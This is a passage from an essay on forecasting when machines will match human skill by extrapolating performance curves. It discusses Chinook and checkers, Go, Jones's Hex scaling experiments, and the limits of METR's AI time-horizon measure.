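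4. The forecaster can project the hardware, including what a sponsor will pay. Ordinary processors were fairly predictable. The record chess machine was not, because custom chips and IBM's money supplied most of its speed. The condition has probably failed if record speeds stay flat for years and then jump, or if one buyer accounts for most of the growth. The forecaster then has to work out what that buyer wants and when it will stop paying, as IBM did once Deep Blue had won.

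5. The target stays nearly fixed. If the target moves at a fraction f of the machine's rate, the wait is 1/(1 − f) times as long. In chess f was about one-fifth, which made the wait about a quarter longer. If f were one-half, the wait would double. The condition can also fail if people learn to exploit the machine's weaknesses, or if judges change the definition of success as machines get close to it.

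6. People keep improving the programs. Chess had annual computer tournaments from 1970 and many competing teams, and better programs may have supplied about half of the long-run gain. A forecast that counts on this should look for years without a new program, and for progress that depends on a single team.

### Checkers

Checkers lacked the steady software work that the method needs, though it otherwise looks like an easier case than chess. The programs use the same alpha-beta search, a position without captures has only about 10 legal moves, and players have ratings. After Arthur Samuel's program won a single publicised game in 1963, many people wrongly concluded that computers had mastered checkers, and most researchers turned to chess. Apart from a program at Duke University in the 1970s, little happened until 1989, when Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began work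 on Chinook. A forecaster would have had almost no new ratings to plot for 25 years.

The champion was also much closer to perfect play than any chess champion. Marion Tinsley had lost only five games since 1950 when he met Chinook in August 1992. He won that match four to two, with 33 draws. By Elo's formula, that score corresponds to a rating gap of 18 points. A chess program of the period would have closed that gap with about a quarter of a doubling in speed.

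In *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search*, Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993) concluded from the match that existing brute-force techniques alone would not defeat human champions in games as complex as checkers. They argued that extra search eventually stops being worth the added computation, and that checkers programs were close to that point. They described their evidence as anecdotal.

Schaeffer's *Checkers* describes an exhibition game, played before the match, that Chinook lost to Tinsley through a mistake on its tenth move. Tinsley quickly saw a clear win. Chinook was searching at least 15 plies, but its evaluation showed no trouble until 34 plies later. To avoid the mistake by search alone, it might have needed to look 34 plies deeper.

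With 10 moves per position and perfect move ordering, two extra plies take ten times the work, so 34 extra plies take 10^17 times the work. Schaeffer thought that computers might become another 1,000 times faster over the next few decades, which would add about six plies. The 10^17 figure is an upper limit, since a better evaluation function could have recognised the danger much earlier. Schaeffer's point was that the program needed knowledge of long-term consequences that it could not reach by searching.

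The 1992 games are more ambiguous. In *The Silicon Graphics World Checkers Championship*, Schaeffer traces trouble in two games to a gap in Chinook's knowledge. Chinook underestimated the danger to "loose men", pieces that an enemy king could attack from behind. It lost one of these games and drew the other only because Tinsley missed a win. But Schaeffer also found that Chinook would have avoided the decisive mistake in the lost game with a few more minutes of search, and that a computer twice as fast would have drawn. He immediately called this point "silly", because deeper search can eventually correct any mistake. The loss can therefore be explained by either missing knowledge or too little search, and six decisive games are too few to show which mattered more.

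Matches between versions of a program gave more systematic evidence. Chinook's programmers had played it against itself at different depths and found that the gain from extra depth shrank as the search got deeper. Fierz (2003), in *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*, objected that their matches had only 40 games each, which by his recollection left an error of five or six percentage points, or about 35 to 40 rating points. But he had repeated the experiment with his own checkers program in much longer matches and got the same result, this time with statistical significance.

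Fierz suspected a cause peculiar to checkers. Players must capture when they can, so pieces leave the board quickly and searches soon reach an endgame database, a stored list of positions with known results. A program can then go wrong only in perhaps the first 10 to 20 moves. Deeper searches reach the database even sooner, which leaves fewer moves where searching deeper still could help. Fierz therefore expected no such decline in chess, where he estimated that about 100 moves pass before the databases matter.

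Heinz's experiment with Fritz had already shown a decline in chess, so databases can't be the whole explanation. In *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) compared chess, checkers and Othello. They argued that the apparently constant gain in chess was misleading and was due to properties of chess and of the programs that played it. They thought checkers programs had reached a flatter part of the curve that chess programs would eventually reach too.

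Chinook and Tinsley met again in August 1994. Chinook now ran on a computer with twice as many processors, each about five times as fast, so it could search at least two plies deeper. Its programmers had also corrected its evaluation function, enlarged its endgame databases and given it 12 times as much opening knowledge. After six draws, Tinsley withdrew because of ill health and resigned the title to Chinook. Doctors diagnosed cancer the following week, and he died in April 1995, so nobody found out whether the new version could have beaten him. Chinook defended the title against Don Lafferty, probably the next-best player, by drawing one match and winning another with one win and 31 draws. When the team retired Chinook from human competition in 1997, its rating was about 200 points above the best human's.

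This outcome does not refute the claim that brute force alone would fail, because the team improved everything at once. But it does show that such a claim is little help in predicting when a machine will succeed. Within five years of the 1992 match, Chinook was well ahead of every living player. Schaeffer had also expected that the obstacles he met in checkers would make it difficult to challenge Kasparov successfully before the end of the 1990s. Deep Blue's builders overcame them before then, using knowledge as well as speed.

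Schaeffer was more perceptive about money. He estimated conservatively that the checkers project needed $100,000 a year even if a sponsor supplied all the computing for free, and that an equivalent chess project might cost more. A sponsor could expect publicity and a chance to show off its hardware, but in his experience research results were not "a big selling point". Silicon Graphics provided an eight-processor computer for the 1992 match, which let Chinook search up to two plies deeper than before. So even in checkers, which has a smaller search tree than chess, the speed of the machine depended partly on whether a company wanted the publicity.

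### Go and Hex

In Go, faster computers did little for programs built like chess programs. A position has roughly 250 legal moves, so even perfectly ordered alpha-beta search takes about 16 times as much work for each extra ply. A thousandfold gain in speed adds two and a half plies, compared with nearly four in chess. The programs also had no good evaluation function, because Go has nothing as informative as the count of pieces in chess, and the fate of a group of stones may depend on moves far beyond the search. From 2006, programmers turned to Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates a position's value by playing many partly random games from it and concentrates on the moves that do best. These programs did improve when they played more games per move, so a technology curve made sense for them, but it would have left out the next change of method. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this kind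 of search with neural networks and beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in 2016. Measuring the slope of the old programs would have given a forecaster almost no help in predicting that date.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, tested the link between computing power and strength under much better control, using the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Hex has no draws, and the experimenter can make it harder by enlarging the board. For boards up to 9×9, Jones could also compare his programs with MoHex, an existing program that plays perfectly, to see how far each was from the best possible result, which nobody can do in chess.

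Jones used AlphaZero's method, in which a neural network learns by playing against itself with the help of a tree search. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training. On each board size, he matched every version against every other for 1,024 games, half with each colour. He then took the highest rating any network reached for a given amount of training computation.

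At first, the programs played at random and extra computation made no difference. Then the best rating rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in computation, until play was nearly perfect and the rating levelled off. The slope was the same on every board and equals about 150 points per doubling, which gives the stronger side an expected score of 70%. Jones rounds this to winning two-thirds of the time.

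Jones points out that a simple model gives almost the same figure. In it, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws holds two-thirds of all the numbers, so it wins two-thirds of the games. With ten times as many, it wins 10 games out of 11. In Elo's formula these are leads of 120 and 400 points, so rating rises in an exact straight line with the logarithm of computation. Jones says the resemblance may be a coincidence, but the model shows how a straight technology curve could arise without any special property of chess or Hex.

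Jones could also use the boards to test extrapolation in a way that chess forecasters never could. He fitted his curve to the results on smaller boards and used it to predict the results on larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and each additional small board reduced the error. Perfect play took about seven times as much computation for each step up in board size, so the 9×9 board needed nearly 120,000 times as much as the 3×3.

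The Hex result also depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. The straight line describes the best network at each level of computation. Any single network improved for a while and then levelled off, and enlarging a trained network's search during play produced the same kind of flattening. To stay on the line, Jones had to keep moving to larger networks. A chess forecaster who timed one program on faster and faster computers could likewise see the gain shrink while the best programs of each year continued to improve.

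Jones had an easier task than a forecaster would. He ran all the training himself with one method, so nobody had to predict budgets or inventions. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't test whether a rating earned against programs holds against a human champion. The slope also depended somewhat on the opponents. It rose from about 510 to 600 points per tenfold increase in computation when he rated every program against a single strong one. Jones cautions that the smooth progress could be a peculiarity of Hex. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found the same logarithmic pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, again using the best network size for each amount of computation. That makes a peculiarity of Hex less likely, though all three games have simple rules and a clear winner.

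### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a measure that people extrapolate in much the same way. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that an AI system will succeed half the time. The measure partly meets the condition of a shared scale, because people and AI systems attempt the same tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported in January that few tasks were left that the latest models could not do. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. That was still the latest entry in August. Nobody can therefore measure the slope close to a target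 such as a month's work. The estimates also depend on the choice of statistical model. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. METR fits its trend to release dates, as Levy did with chess ratings, so the trend can't show whether more computing power lengthens the horizon, or what would happen if companies spent less. Work on the software has been steady, with new models joining the chart on 15 dates between March 2025 and May 2026. A target in hours also stays fixed, but it may not represent the event that people want to forecast. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, since its tasks are tidier than most real work and need less background knowledge.
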